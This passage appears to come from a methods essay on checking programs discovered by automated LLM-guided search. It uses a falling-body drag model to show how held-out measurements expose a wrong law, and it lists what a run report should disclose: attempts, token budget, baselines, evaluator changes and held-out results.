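The linear and quadratic drag laws make nearly the same predictions for the first two seconds after release. At ten seconds, the linear law predicts 36 m/s and the quadratic law 20 m/s, so a single reading from the same sensor, which has an error of 0.5 m/s, is enough to choose between them. This sixth check is the one that exposes the wrong drag law. Dropping a heavier body would also expose it.

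The reviewer should write down both predictions before making the measurement. Otherwise, they could easily refit c to the new reading, report that the program now covers ten seconds, and lose the evidence against it. Passing would not establish the exact drag law, because a program in which drag grows as v^1.95 would predict about 20.2 m/s, which this sensor could not distinguish from 20 m/s.

An expert might have caught the error sooner. Drag is proportional to speed for very small, slow objects such as fog droplets, but not for a body that reaches 15 m/s in two seconds. Reading the code comes last in the table because evolved programs can run to hundreds of lines, and the fourth check may already have removed many of those lines. When the new mechanism is only one line long, the reviewer should ask the expert first.

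The expert needs the fitted constants as well as the code, because the optimiser may have left a mechanism with almost no effect, as it did in one of the cosmology runs. Plausibility is not enough either, as Cozzuto's coherent but harmful game strategy shows. An expert can compare a mechanism only with what people already know. If nobody had studied drag, the linear law would have looked sensible, and only the longer fall would have revealed the mistake.

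### What a report of a run should disclose

Readers can carry out few of these checks unless the report of a run includes the necessary facts. For the falling body, most of those facts fit in a short table.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attempts | Five runs of 100 trials; four ended with linear drag, one with quadratic |
| Budget | 500 simulations and about 10 million tokens |
| Tuned baseline | Error of 2.5 m/s before tuning and 0.86 after, with g free to vary |
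| Changes to the evaluator | None |
| Held-out results | Within 0.5 m/s in a second laboratory; 16 m/s too fast after ten seconds |

A report of the result should count every attempt, including crashed candidates, abandoned runs and trial runs made during setup, and should state the rule for choosing the winner. Without the number of attempts, nobody can estimate how much of the best score is luck. A list of the edits that led to the winner is not enough, because Pelleriti and colleagues found that most of a run's budget goes to branches that contribute nothing to the final program. Cozzuto's public archive is a good example of what to keep, as it includes the prompts, the model's replies, the generated code, and the records of validation and errors.

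Oved and colleagues recommend reporting the budget in tokens as well as proposals, which takes no extra measurement because the logs already contain the token counts. When each simulation takes hours, processor time matters more. The time people spent writing the evaluator and the prompts also belongs with these figures, as do the prompts themselves. Gideoni and colleagues ask anyone who announces a discovery to disclose the expert knowledge supplied to the search, since it may have contributed more than the search did.

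The entry for the tuned baseline should list the constants the optimiser could change and the number of simulations it used. The entry for changes to the evaluator is rarely "none", because someone has usually closed a loophole or added a missing requirement partway through. Readers need to know what changed, when, and whether the harness re-scored the earlier candidates.

A report of held-out scores should include where the data came from and how often anyone looked at it before the final test. It should also include the results that went badly. The most useful entry in the table is the error after ten seconds. A report that stopped at the second laboratory would have had accurate figures but left readers trusting the wrong law.
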